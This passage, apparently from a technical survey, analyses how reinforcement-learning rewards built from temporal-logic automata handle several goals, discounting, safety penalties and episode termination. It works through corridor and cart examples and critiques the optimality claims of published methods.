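They also show that the agent cannot keep earning rewards forever by visiting only some of the goals. Under a fixed policy, the product eventually settles into a group of states that it revisits forever. Within this group, the agent earns rewards either for every accepting set or for none. If it could earn the reward for yellow there but never reached green, its first visit to yellow would set the yellow bit, nothing would clear that bit, and the rewarded transition could not happen again. From this they derive that, if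 some policy on the product satisfies the formula with a probability above zero, then so does an optimal policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1. This guarantee is much weaker than satisfying the formula with the highest possible probability, which they leave to future work.

Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) use almost the same construction in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*. Their states are pairs (q, T), where T is the set of accepting sets the run has not yet visited in the current round. They too warn that the original automaton can fail when the policy is deterministic, and object that the earlier frontier function does not record which sets the agent has visited. They write that, in practice, a one-hot encoding based on the indices of the accepting sets can represent T.

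The record makes the automaton larger. For n accepting sets, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible memory vectors, since the vector with all bits set never persists. In the worst case, each state of the original automaton needs a copy for every vector, which means 3 copies for two goals, 31 for five, and 1,023 for ten. States from which the run can no longer succeed don't need separate copies, and Oura and colleagues merge them into one.

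Cai and colleagues say that their construction adds no computational complexity. This is reasonable for the work at each step, because the agent only updates T and doesn't have to build the whole automaton in advance. But a Q-table still needs separate entries for every combination of s, q and T that the agent meets, and the agent has to gather experience for each one.

### Turning several accepting sets into one

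The older solution uses a counter to convert the generalised automaton into a plain Büchi automaton. The new automaton consists of n copies of the original. It stays in copy 1 until it visits F₁, then moves to copy 2, where it stays until it visits F₂, and so on. After a visit to Fₙ it returns to copy 1, and only this last move is accepting. For the cart, this conversion gives the automaton with "yellow next" and "green next".

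For n goals, the counter needs n copies, while the memory vector needs 2ⁿ − 1. Oura and colleagues therefore estimate that their automaton is about (2ⁿ − 1)/n times as large as the converted one. The ratio is 1.5 for two goals, 6.2 for five and about 102 for ten.

With a single accepting set, the agent also needs no memory beyond the product state. Its target stays the same after every visit, so the best action in a state never depends on earlier visits. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) relies on this fact and considers only memoryless policies.

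The disadvantage is that rewards become rarer. The four rules treat the same six visits as follows, with yellow first in the counter's order:

| Rule | y | y | g | y | g | g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in any accepting state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Accepting frontier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Memory vector | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Counter with one accepting set | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

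With ten goals, an agent using the counter receives a reward once per round, after visiting all ten in the prescribed order. An agent that starts by exploring at random may take a very long time to do this even once, and until then its table reflects only zero rewards. With the memory vector, the agent receives a reward for the first goal it reaches, whichever it is, and for each new one after that.

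The fixed order can also make the agent travel further than it has to, even though it still satisfies the formula. If four goals stand at the corners of a square, the shortest round follows the sides, but a counter that lists opposite corners one after the other rewards the agent for crossing the square diagonally twice in each round. The memory vector leaves the order open, so the agent can learn the shorter round.

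Rewarding progress towards the accepting state as well would make the counter's rewards more frequent, but it brings back the original problem in another form. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) gives the example of an automaton whose accepting state, 3, lies on the cycle 3, 1, 2. If the agent is rewarded for every transition on that cycle, it can repeat a different cycle, 1, 2, 0, and keep collecting the reward for moving from 1 to 2 without ever reaching state 3. The remedy, which resembles the accepting frontier, is to reward each transition only once until the run reaches an accepting state, after which it can be rewarded again.

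### Testing the three methods in eight rooms

Oura and colleagues compared the memory vector, the counter and the accepting frontier on a simulated robot in a building with eight rooms and one corridor. From the corridor, the robot can try to enter any room. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. In the rooms it can try to move right, left, up or down, and with probability 0.1 it goes in the opposite direction. Four of the rooms are unsafe. The task is to keep entering two particular safe rooms from the corridor, in any order, and never to enter an unsafe one. The formula is the same as the cart's but with different labels, and the corridor corresponds to the middle cell.

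All three methods used Q-learning with a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95. The probability of a random action fell as the robot visited a state more often. Oura and colleagues ran 100 separate learning sessions and report a training length of 1,000 episodes and 10,000 iterations.

Both the memory vector and the counter led to policies that satisfied the task, but learning was faster with the memory vector. Oura and colleagues attribute this to the counter fixing the order of the two rooms and having fewer rewarded transitions. They measured progress by the average reward per episode. Because the memory vector gives two rewards per round and the counter only one, the heights of the two learning curves are not comparable, though the time each takes to level off is still informative.

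The accepting frontier produced a policy that failed the task. As long as the robot avoided the unsafe rooms, the automaton stayed in one state, so the robot always chose the same room from the corridor. More training could not have helped, because no deterministic policy on that product satisfies the formula. The result was the same when Oura and colleagues put the acceptance marks on states instead of transitions. They note that a designer could fix this by adding automaton states that record the order of the visits, but would have to do so by hand for each task.

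This experiment is strong evidence against using the frontier without storing it in the state, since a single counterexample is enough. It is weaker evidence for preferring the memory vector to the counter. With two goals, the memory vector gives the robot more frequent rewards and needs only three copies of the automaton, compared with the counter's two. With ten goals, it would need about a hundred times as many states as the counter, and the experiment does not test whether more frequent rewards would still justify the extra states.

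## When frequent goal rewards outweigh safety, and how discounting is changed to prevent it

Recording the outstanding goals stops the cart from earning rewards forever at a single goal, but it does not keep the cart off red. Under the rewards described so far, a cart that touches red loses only its future rewards, because the automaton enters a sink where it can earn no more. If a dangerous route leads to the goals quickly enough, a cart that maximises its discounted return will take it and risk that loss.

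### A faster route with a risk of disaster

Hahn and colleagues gave a small counterexample in 2018 with the formula □¬b ∧ □◇g. The agent moves between four cells, of which one is blue and forbidden and two are green. One action in the starting cell leads to success with probability 1. Another action reaches a green cell with probability p, and from there the agent can earn a reward at every step, but with probability 1 − p it ends in the blue cell. If every accepting transition earns one unit and nothing else earns or costs anything, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risk whenever p is above ½. (The caption to their diagram names the second green cell as the other outcome. That must be a slip, since the action would then be harmless.)

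The cart can face the same choice. Suppose it starts at a junction between two corridors. The left one is the corridor from the last section, with yellow and green at the ends and a blank cell in the middle. The cart enters through the blank cell and then reaches a goal every second step. In the right corridor, yellow and green lie side by side, so the cart can earn a reward at every step once inside. But the entrance is slippery, so the cart lands in yellow with probability 0.9 and slides on to red with probability 0.1.

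Let the state include the memory vector, and let every rewarded visit earn 1. The expected returns are

left: γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

right: 0.9 · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.9 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the left corridor is worth 49.7 and the right one 90. The cart therefore learns to go right, although going left satisfies the formula with probability 1 and going right only with probability 0.9.

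Raising γ does not make the left corridor the better choice. At γ = 0.999, the return is about 500 for the left corridor and 900 for the right. The right corridor is worth 0.9 · (1 + γ)/γ times as much as the left one, and this ratio stays above 1.8 for every γ below 1. A larger γ makes the agent look further ahead and give more weight to what it loses in a crash, but it also makes the faster rewards more valuable, and the two effects almost cancel.

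If the entrance is safe with probability p, the right corridor has the higher return whenever p is above γ/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 this threshold is 0.4975, so the cart would enter even if the chance of a crash were just over 50%. As γ tends to 1, the threshold tends to ½, the value in Hahn and colleagues' example. The right corridor also has the higher average reward per step (0.9, compared with 0.5 on the left), so replacing the discounted return with this average does not help.

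*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. An electrical wire dangles across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid it by going from A through D and C to B and returning the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens a shorter round. If the robot earns a reward for each completed round, trying the repair has the higher expected discounted return. If the four sides are equally long, the safe round covers six sides and the short one covers four, so for γ close to 1 the risky plan earns about 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2 times as much as the safe one. The robot would try the repair for any damage probability below about one third.

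A designer could add a penalty for touching red, which the next section discusses. The other remedy changes the discounting and needs no penalty.

### Discounting only when a reward arrives

Ordinary discounting makes the return depend on how many steps pass between rewards. The formula sets no deadline, so those steps should not matter. The repair is to discount only at rewarded steps:

- at a rewarded step, the agent receives 1 − η, and everything after it counts η times as much
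- at any other step, the agent receives 0, and later rewards keep their full weight

Here η is a constant between 0 and 1. A run with K rewarded steps then has the return

(1 − η)(1 + η + η² + … + η^(K−1)) = 1 − η^K

and a run with infinitely many rewarded steps has the return 1. It makes no difference whether the cart needs two steps or two thousand to reach the next goal.

In the left corridor the rewards never stop, so its value is exactly 1. In the right corridor the rewards continue forever with probability 0.9 and never start with probability 0.1, so its value is 0.9. These values equal the probabilities of satisfying the specification, and maximizing value now leads the cart into the safe left corridor.

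The only change to the Q-learning update is that its discount factor is η after a rewarded step and 1 after any other. This rule is also called "eventual discounting". Without discounting between rewards, the equations for the values can have more than one solution, which matters for convergence.

### Why the value tends to the satisfaction probability

The values in the two corridors are exact because a cart that fails there receives no reward. In general, a cart can visit a few goals before it fails, which makes its value slightly too high.

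Let K again be the number of rewarded steps in a run. With the outstanding goals recorded in the state, K is infinite exactly when the automaton accepts the run. For a policy π, the value therefore splits into two parts:

V(π) = Pr(π ⊨ φ) + E( 1 − η^K on runs where K is finite, 0 on the others )

The second part is the error. It is never negative, so the value never falls below the satisfaction probability.

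To bound it from above, note that 1 − η^K equals 1 − η times a sum of K terms, none of which exceeds 1. Hence 1 − η^K ≤ (1 − η)K. In a finite product, under a policy that depends only on the product state, every run eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves. If the run fails, that set contains no rewarded steps, so all its rewards come before it settles. Let f be the expected number of rewarded steps before a run settles. This number is finite, and

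Pr(π ⊨ φ) ≤ V(π) ≤ Pr(π ⊨ φ) + (1 − η) · f

As η tends to 1, the last term goes to zero and the value tends to the satisfaction probability.

Suppose the cart visits yellow once and then slides on to red. Its satisfaction probability is 0, but at η = 0.99 its value is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. This error is small, but it grows if a failing policy collects many rewards before failing.

Take a third corridor in which the cart attempts to reach a goal at every step, and each attempt sends it on to red with probability 0.01. It makes 99 rewarded visits on average, but it touches red sooner or later with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. Its value x solves

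x = 0.99 · ( (1 − η) + ηx ), which gives x = 0.99(1 − η) / (1 − 0.99η)

At η = 0.99, the corridor's value is about 0.50. If the only alternative is a leap that lands in a safe loop with probability 0.4 and on red otherwise, the cart will choose the corridor, even though it is certain to fail there. It chooses the leap only if η is above about 0.993. At η = 0.9999, the corridor's value is only 0.01, far below the leap's value of about 0.4.

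### Letting each goal end the run in success

Hahn and colleagues obtained the same values in 2018 by changing the environment instead of the discounting. They added a new state t to the product that the run cannot leave. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and with probability ζ the run continues as before. The agent earns a reward only in t, so its goal is to maximize the probability of reaching t.

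A run that takes K accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζ^K, the same expression as before with ζ in place of η. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1. The construction thus turns a task of endless repetition into one of reaching a single state, which ordinary learning algorithms can handle.

Similarly, under ordinary discounting, a return with discount factor γ equals the expected undiscounted reward of a run that stops with probability 1 − γ after every step. Because the run can stop after any step, the agent has reason to hurry. In Hahn and colleagues' construction, the run stops only at a goal, and stopping there counts as success.

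The drawback is that the reward comes late. At ζ = 0.99, the agent needs 100 accepting transitions on average before it reaches t. This takes about 200 moves in the left corridor if every goal visit there is an accepting transition. At ζ = 0.9999, it takes about 20,000 moves. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that learning then requires long episodes, and they remove the delay in two stages.

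They first keep the random ending but pay the agent 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it leads to t. A run can enter t only once, and each accepting transition enters it with the same probability, so

probability of reaching t = (1 − ζ) · expected number of accepting transitions before the run ends

Maximising the number of paid transitions is therefore the same as maximising the probability of reaching t.

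They then remove the random ending as well. With it, a run would still be going after i accepting transitions with probability ζⁱ, so the learner can instead let every run continue and give a reward of ζⁱ for the next accepting transition. This discounts by ζ only at accepting transitions. Apart from the constant factor 1 − ζ, it is the rule derived above.

All these versions give every policy the same value up to that factor, so they rank policies identically. But in the 2018 version the agent can complete dozens of rounds without receiving a reward, while in the last version it receives one at every accepting transition.

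### How close to 1 is close enough

In 2018 Hahn and colleagues also proved that some threshold for ζ always exists in a finite product, and gave a condition that is enough to guarantee the right choice:

(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ

Here f_max is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that depend only on the product state. The gap δ is the difference between the highest and next-highest satisfaction probabilities that such policies achieve.

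The proof follows from the two-sided bound. A suboptimal policy has a satisfaction probability at least δ below the highest, and its value exceeds its own satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ) · f_max. If this excess is smaller than δ, the policy's value stays below the highest satisfaction probability. An optimal policy's value is at least that high, so the optimal policy has the higher value.

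For the choice between the doomed corridor and the leap, f_max is 99 and δ is 0.4, so the bound requires ζ to be above about 0.996. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the choice is correct whenever ζ is above 0.993. If the leap succeeded only one time in a hundred, δ would be 0.01 and the bound would require ζ to be above about 0.9999.

A designer needs the transition probabilities to do this calculation, but a model-free learner does not have them. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticises existing methods because their proofs of optimality depend on parameters, and it is unclear how to choose them.

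If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, Hahn and colleagues' construction works for every ζ between 0 and 1, so no threshold is necessary. A policy reaches t with probability 1 only if it can never settle in a failing set of states, so no failing policy can reach t with the same probability as a perfect one. The difference in probability can still be too small for a learner to detect.

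Hahn and colleagues demonstrated this with an environment called "deferred", in which the agent chooses once between two chains of states. Every transition in the first chain is accepting, but the chain ends in a loop with no accepting transitions. The second chain has no accepting transitions before it reaches an accepting loop at the end. So choosing the first chain always fails and choosing the second always succeeds.

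The environment has 41 states, which suggests about 20 per chain. With 20 accepting transitions, the value of the first choice is 1 − ζ²⁰, while the value of the second is 1 for every ζ:

| ζ | First choice (always fails) | Second choice (always succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 1 |

Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five experiments for each value of ζ. With ζ close to 0, the learner rated the two choices as equally good. Their software picks at random between equally rated actions, and the resulting policy succeeded with probability 0.5. As they raised ζ, the success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1 once the learner could tell the choices apart. The estimated value of the first choice kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

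The experiment gives reason to avoid small values of ζ, but it does not show that a designer can simply choose a very large one. At ζ = 0.9999, a run that took an accepting transition at each of its 80 steps would reach t with a probability of only 0.8 per cent. Q-learning still worked at this value, but the environment had only one decision, so the result is little evidence about tasks in which the agent must first find the goals.

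### Which discounting the optimality theorem needs

Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that for a discount factor close enough to 1, a policy that maximises the expected return under their reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. If they mean an ordinary discount factor, the two corridors are a counterexample, because the right one has the higher return for every γ. The memory vector does not cause this, since the cart still goes right with the counter automaton, which has a single accepting set and gives rewards half as often in both corridors.

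The theorem needs a discount factor that depends on the reward. Hasanbeig and colleagues introduce one earlier in the paper as a "possible tuning strategy":

γ(s) = η if the step brings a positive reward, and 1 otherwise

The paper's proof gives every satisfying run the return r_p/(1 − η), where r_p is the constant reward for an outstanding goal. This is correct only if steps without a reward do not discount later rewards. The main result therefore requires this form of discounting, which the paper presents as optional.

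Their written formula for the return also needs care, because it raises η to the number of positive rewards observed at the current state rather than in the whole run. Read literally, it would give a loop that earns rewards in two different states twice the return of a loop that earns them in only one, and the cart could again prefer the wrong policy. Their Q-learning update multiplies the discount factors along the run, which counts all the rewards together and agrees with the proof.

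The theorem also requires the state to include the outstanding goals, as the three-cell corridor showed, and η must exceed a threshold that depends on the environment. A finite product has only finitely many deterministic policies, so one threshold works for all policies. Hasanbeig and colleagues also state the theorem for continuous environments, where infinitely many policies can have satisfaction probabilities arbitrarily close to the best. The gap δ can then shrink to zero, in which case this argument gives no threshold.

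The theorem does not cover Hasanbeig and colleagues' neural network version. Their printed loss function uses a single factor γ for all steps, which is ordinary discounting. Switching to the reward-dependent rule would not be enough, because random noise makes every reward positive in this version, so the rule would discount every step. They say that convergence guarantees for neural networks are not well developed, so they do not claim that a trained network is optimal.

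From the theorem they derive a formula for reading the highest satisfaction probability off the learned value U:

Pr_max(s) = (1 − η)/r_p · U(s)

With r_p = 1 and η = 0.99, a value of 100 corresponds to a probability of 1, and a value of 90 to 0.9. This is useful because it gives the value a learner already stores a meaning that a person can check. The paper presents this correspondence as a way to quantify how safe the learned policy is.

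The formula is exact only in the limit as η approaches 1. For η below 1, it includes rewards from runs that later fail, so even with perfectly learned values it can overstate the probability and never understates it. In the doomed corridor at η = 0.99, it gives about 0.50 for a cart that will touch red with probability 1. Someone deciding whether a controller is safe enough to use would rather have an estimate that errs too low. Before relying on this one, they would need a bound on the number of rewards a failing run can collect, or a separate test of the finished policy.

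### Keeping a slight discount between goals

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses one discount factor for accepting states and another for all other states. In the notation used here, a goal step earns 1 − η and discounts by η, while any other step earns nothing and discounts by γ, which is slightly below 1. Keeping γ below 1 avoids multiple solutions but restores some of the incentive to reach goals quickly.

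How much pressure depends on how the two factors compare. Suppose the cart is in a safe loop and reaches a goal every n steps. Just before a goal step, its value V satisfies V = (1 − η) + ηγ^(n−1) V, and therefore

V = (1 − η) / (1 − ηγ^(n−1))

This should be 1 for every n, because the loop satisfies the formula with certainty. At η = 0.99 the values are:

| Steps per goal | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 1 |
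|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9999, the cart correctly chooses the safe corridor when its loop takes two steps per goal. If the loop took 100 steps, its value would be 0.51, and the cart would choose the risky corridor, whose value is 0.9.

When both factors are close to 1, the value is approximately

V ≈ 1 / ( 1 + (n − 1) · (1 − γ)/(1 − η) )

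This approaches 1 for every n only if the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − η) tends to 0 as both discount factors tend to 1. So γ must approach 1 much faster than η, for example with 1 − γ = (1 − η)². At η = 0.999 and γ = 0.999999, the 100-step loop has a value of about 0.91. If the two factors are equal, the ratio stays at 1 and the value tends to 1/n, which measures how often the cart reaches goals rather than whether it keeps reaching them.

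Hahn and colleagues objected in 2020 that the two discount factors are not independent and that a single factor is simpler. The objection is fair when it comes to choosing parameters, because a designer with two factors needs to know both how long the safe loops are and how many rewards a failing run can collect. But the second factor also has a purpose in learning, so simplicity alone does not decide which scheme is better.

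### Averaging over one endless run

Kazemi and colleagues drop discounting. They argue that discounting suits agents that restart after each episode, whereas a temporal logic formula concerns one infinite run. Their agent learns without restarts and maximises the average reward per step.

Averaging goal rewards gives the wrong answer in the two corridors, as shown above. Kazemi and colleagues rule out such cases by restricting the environment and the formula. The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The formula must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so if any finite sequence is added to the start.

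The cart's goals, □◇y ∧ □◇g, meet the second condition, because changing a finite beginning of a run doesn't change what happens infinitely often in it. The safety requirement □¬u does not, because one early visit to red violates it whatever follows. Their guarantee therefore covers the cart's task only without the red zone. Under both restrictions, the highest satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, so the agent never has to weigh faster goals against a lasting failure.

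The automaton can still create a trap. For (◇□a) ∨ (◇□¬a), it commits either to a forever or to ¬a forever, and after one commitment it cannot make the other. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment as it is. The rewards are

1 for an accepting transition, c for a reset, and 0 otherwise

where c is negative. Resetting is harmless to the formula if it happens finitely often, because a finite beginning cannot spoil an absolute liveness property. An agent that resets forever may never satisfy it, so c must be low enough to make that unprofitable. The condition is

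c < −1/p_min

where p_min is a lower bound on how often resets occur in the long run, taken over the deterministic memoryless policies on the product that keep resetting. If the most sparing of these policies resets once in 50 steps, c must be below −50. With c = −60, a policy that resets that often and earns 1 at each of the other 49 steps averages (49 − 60)/50 = −0.22. A policy that eventually stops resetting averages at least 0, so it is always better.

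An optimal policy with a positive average reward must then satisfy the formula with probability 1. The resets make every part of the product reachable from every other, so all the loops in which the agent might settle must have the same average under an optimal policy. Otherwise the agent could move to a better loop. If this average is positive, each of these loops contains an accepting transition.

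The argument holds only if the policy depends on nothing but the product state. For the task ◇□a, Kazemi and colleagues describe an agent that sees a once and resets, sees it twice and resets, then three times, and so on. The resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of an agent that sees a forever. But it fails the task because it never stops resetting.

For learning they use differential Q-learning, which subtracts a running estimate r̄ of the average reward instead of discounting. After each step the agent calculates the error

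r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and uses it to adjust both the table entry and r̄. Like the discounting threshold, the bound on c depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

Kazemi and colleagues published an earlier version in 2022 for communicating environments. The 2026 paper extends it to weakly communicating ones, which may also contain states that the agent must eventually leave for good. The formula must then keep its truth value when a finite beginning is removed, as well as when one is added. □◇y ∧ □◇g meets this condition. The extension still does not cover the red zone. For formulas that include danger, an average-reward method needs rewards with more memory, such as those in the 2024 paper on optimality-preserving translation.

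### Bringing speed back without trading away safety

When discounting applies only at rewarded steps, the cart's return does not depend on how fast it completes its loops, and neither does the satisfaction probability. A designer who prefers faster loops needs a second objective that cannot override the first.

In 2023 Hahn and colleagues attached ordinary numerical rewards to a Büchi automaton. The agent must first maximise the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often. Among policies that do this equally well, it then chooses the one with the highest discounted sum of numerical rewards. For the office robot, they marked the state that completes a round as accepting. The policy they obtained with Q-learning patrols all four rooms and avoids the wire. The numerical rewards can also express a preferred order of tasks, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so the coffee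 does not get cold.

Kazemi and colleagues combine the two objectives for average rewards and show that an optimal policy may need infinite memory. In their example, the agent must return to state a forever, but it earns 1 per step for staying in another state. If it stays there k times before each visit to a, its average is k/(k + 2), which is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.98 for k = 98. A larger k always earns more, but an agent that never returns violates the formula. No finite-memory policy that satisfies the formula reaches the best possible average of 1, so the designer has to decide what average below 1 is acceptable.

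## Punishing danger and ending the episode

When discounting applies only at rewarded steps, the cart avoids red because touching it cuts off all further rewards. Many designers also want to punish the violation itself. They must also decide what the training program does once the automaton reaches the rejecting sink.

### Zero reward, termination or a penalty

Three treatments are common:

- Zero reward for ever: the episode goes on, but every later reward is 0.
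- Termination with value zero: the program ends the episode and counts the future as worth 0.
- A penalty: the agent receives −C on entering the sink, and the episode ends.

Let G be the discounted reward that the cart has collected before it touches red, and D the product of the discount factors up to that step. The return is G with either zero reward or termination, and G − D·C with the penalty. Each policy therefore has the same value under zero reward as under termination, and only the penalty changes the objective.

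Termination saves time. *LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022), a software tool for their method, allows 4,000 steps per episode by default. Without termination, a cart that touches red at step 50 would spend the remaining 3,950 steps in the sink, where it can gain nothing more.

The equivalence holds only if the agent receives exactly zero reward whenever it is not visiting a goal. The random noise in the rewards of the 2023 neural network version breaks this condition. If the noise lies between 0 and m, a cart that merely stays on the track collects about m/2 per step, for a discounted total of about 50m at γ = 0.99. A cart whose episode ends on red stops collecting this reward, so termination acts as a small, unintended penalty.

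### What the published methods do at the sink

In their 2023 article, Hasanbeig and colleagues give a neutral reward of zero when the agent enters the sink and end the episode there. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* does the same. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) uses the same reward.

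A different paper from 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics* by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, does include a penalty. It gives a negative reward of unstated size whenever the automaton enters the sink. They used this reward for the cart, whose episode ended when it entered red or when the pole tilted by more than 0.21 radians. They also used it for a simulated rover at the Victoria crater on Mars, and say the penalty made the rover's path bend away from the crater. This is plausible, but they report no run of the same method without the penalty, and the loss of future rewards alone could also have taught the rover to keep its distance.

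The 2022 tool's reward definition allows only non-negative values, so it includes no penalty. The −1 that the tool assigns to the sink is the name of an automaton state, not a reward.

These papers define a sink as a set of automaton states that can all reach one another, that lacks at least one accepting set, and that is as large as possible. The definition should also require that the set have no way out. Without this condition, the state "undecided" in the automaton for ◇□y ∨ ◇□g counts as a sink, although the cart can leave it by jumping. A program that followed the definition literally would end the episode before the cart had done anything. The 2020 paper adds in prose that sinks are impossible to escape from, and a program has to check for this.

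Entering a sink also doesn't always involve danger. If the cart jumps to "committed to yellow" and then rolls out of yellow, the automaton enters the sink even though the cart has not crashed. A penalty attached to the sink punishes this wrong guess as heavily as a crash. A designer worried about crashes should attach the penalty to the label u instead.

### The exchange rate between success and danger

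Suppose again that each rewarded step pays 1 − η and that discounting applies only at those steps. As η approaches 1, every run of the cart has one of three returns:

| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| The run satisfies the formula | 1 |
| The cart touches red | −C |
| The cart stays off red but stops visiting a goal | 0 |

The expected return of a policy π is therefore

V(π) = P(satisfied) − C · P(danger)

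Suppose a cart's only route to the goals succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends on red with probability 0.1. If C is the penalty for reaching red, entering the route is worth 0.9 − 0.1C and standing still is worth 0. When C exceeds 9, the cart stands still for ever, which avoids red but never satisfies the formula.

A penalty can also change the choice between two active policies. Let one satisfy the formula with probability 0.90 and touch red with probability 0.10, and let a more cautious one have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05:

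| C | 0.90 satisfied, 0.10 danger | 0.80 satisfied, 0.05 danger | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 20 | −1.10 | −0.20 | 0 |

The bolder policy is better only when C is below 2, because it adds 0.10 in success and 0.05 in danger. Above C = 16, standing still is better than either policy.

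These switches are possible only because a run can fail without touching red, as 15 per cent of runs do under the cautious policy. If every run either satisfied the formula or touched red, P(danger) would equal 1 − P(satisfied), and the value would be (1 + C) · P(satisfied) − C. The value would then rank policies by satisfaction probability whatever C is.

The example refutes a theorem in the 2020 paper that uses the penalty. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability, without limiting the size of the penalty. With C = 5, the cautious policy has the higher return but the lower satisfaction probability. Their proof compares how likely two policies are to reach a point from which positive rewards continue forever, but omits the negative rewards.

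The claim would hold if the penalty were small enough. Let δ again be the gap between the two highest satisfaction probabilities. Moving to a worse policy lowers the satisfaction probability by at least δ and reduces penalties by at most C, so if C is below δ, the move never increases the expected return in the limit. The penalty then only decides between policies that are equally likely to satisfy the formula. But the 2020 paper deals with continuous environments, where the gap can be zero.

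### Reading a penalty in the right units

Most programs do not normalise the rewards, and this makes penalties hard to interpret. If each outstanding goal pays r_p and the penalty in the program is p, a satisfying run returns r_p/(1 − η), and the exchange rate is

C = (1 − η) · p / r_p

With r_p = 1 and p = 10, C is 1 at η = 0.9, 0.1 at η = 0.99 and 0.01 at η = 0.999. Raising η to get closer to the satisfaction probability therefore weakens the penalty by a factor of ten or a hundred, unless p also increases. C = 9 at η = 0.99 requires p = 900.

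At any η below 1, the formula for V is only an approximation. Suppose the cart makes K rewarded visits and then touches red. Its return is

1 − η^K − C · η^K = −C + (1 + C)(1 − η^K)

The last term is the error, which grows with C. The value exceeds P(satisfied) − C · P(danger) by at most (1 + C)(1 − η)f, where f is again the expected number of rewarded steps before a run settles. A designer who wants a large penalty therefore needs a discount factor closer to 1.

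The penalty can still help before η gets that close. The doomed corridor from the last section was worth 0.50 at η = 0.99. With a penalty of C = 1, it is worth 0.4975 − 0.5025 = −0.005, so standing still is better.

With the penalty, the value can also no longer be read as the probability of satisfying the formula. With C = 2, a value of 0.70 could come from either policy in the table, or from a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.70 and never touches red. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proves that values converge to satisfaction probabilities, but the proof relies on there being no negative rewards.

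### Choosing between them

Giving zero reward or ending the episode is reasonable when a violation is just one way of failing the task, as in a game, or in a simulator when the user only wants to know how often a task can succeed. It is also the right choice for someone who wants to get probabilities from the learned values.

A penalty makes sense when touching red does damage beyond the failed task. C is then the number of successful runs the designer would give up to prevent one accident. If a crash destroys a cart worth twenty completed patrols, C = 20 is sensible, and the cart should refuse a route with a 10 per cent risk of a crash.

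Some designers would rather set a limit, such as at most a 5 per cent chance of touching red, and maximise success within it. A penalty cannot always reproduce this choice. Suppose a bold policy has probabilities of 0.90 for success and 0.10 for danger, and a careful one has 0.30 and 0.05. The bold policy beats the careful one for every C below 12, and standing still beats it for every C above 6. So no penalty makes the agent choose the careful policy, although it is the best of the three within the limit. (Tossing a coin at the start between the bold policy and standing still would do better, with 0.45 and 0.05, but no penalty makes the agent strictly prefer the coin.)

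*Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) approaches the balance from the other side. It takes the cost of violations as given and chooses a goal reward r large enough to outweigh it:

P · r ≥ β · N² · |V|

Here N is the number of states in the loop where the agent settles, V is the highest violation cost there, β is the weight on such costs, and P is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a rewarded state from a state in the loop. With ten states, a weight and highest cost of 1, and P = 0.1, the goal reward must be at least 1,000. This bound guarantees that a loop through all the goals is worth at least as much as doing nothing. It suits preferences that the agent should give up when they conflict with the task. It is wrong for a red zone that the cart must never touch, because it puts reaching the goals ahead of avoiding the zone.

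### Penalties under ordinary discounting

Designers often keep an ordinary discount factor and rely on the penalty to stop the agent taking fast but dangerous routes. In the two corridors of the last section, with a reward of 1 per goal and γ = 0.99, the safe corridor was worth 49.7 and the risky one 90. A penalty of p lowers the risky corridor's value by 0.1p, so the cart chooses the safe corridor once p exceeds about 403. At γ = 0.999, the penalty has to exceed about 4,000, so a penalty that works for one discount factor can fail for another.

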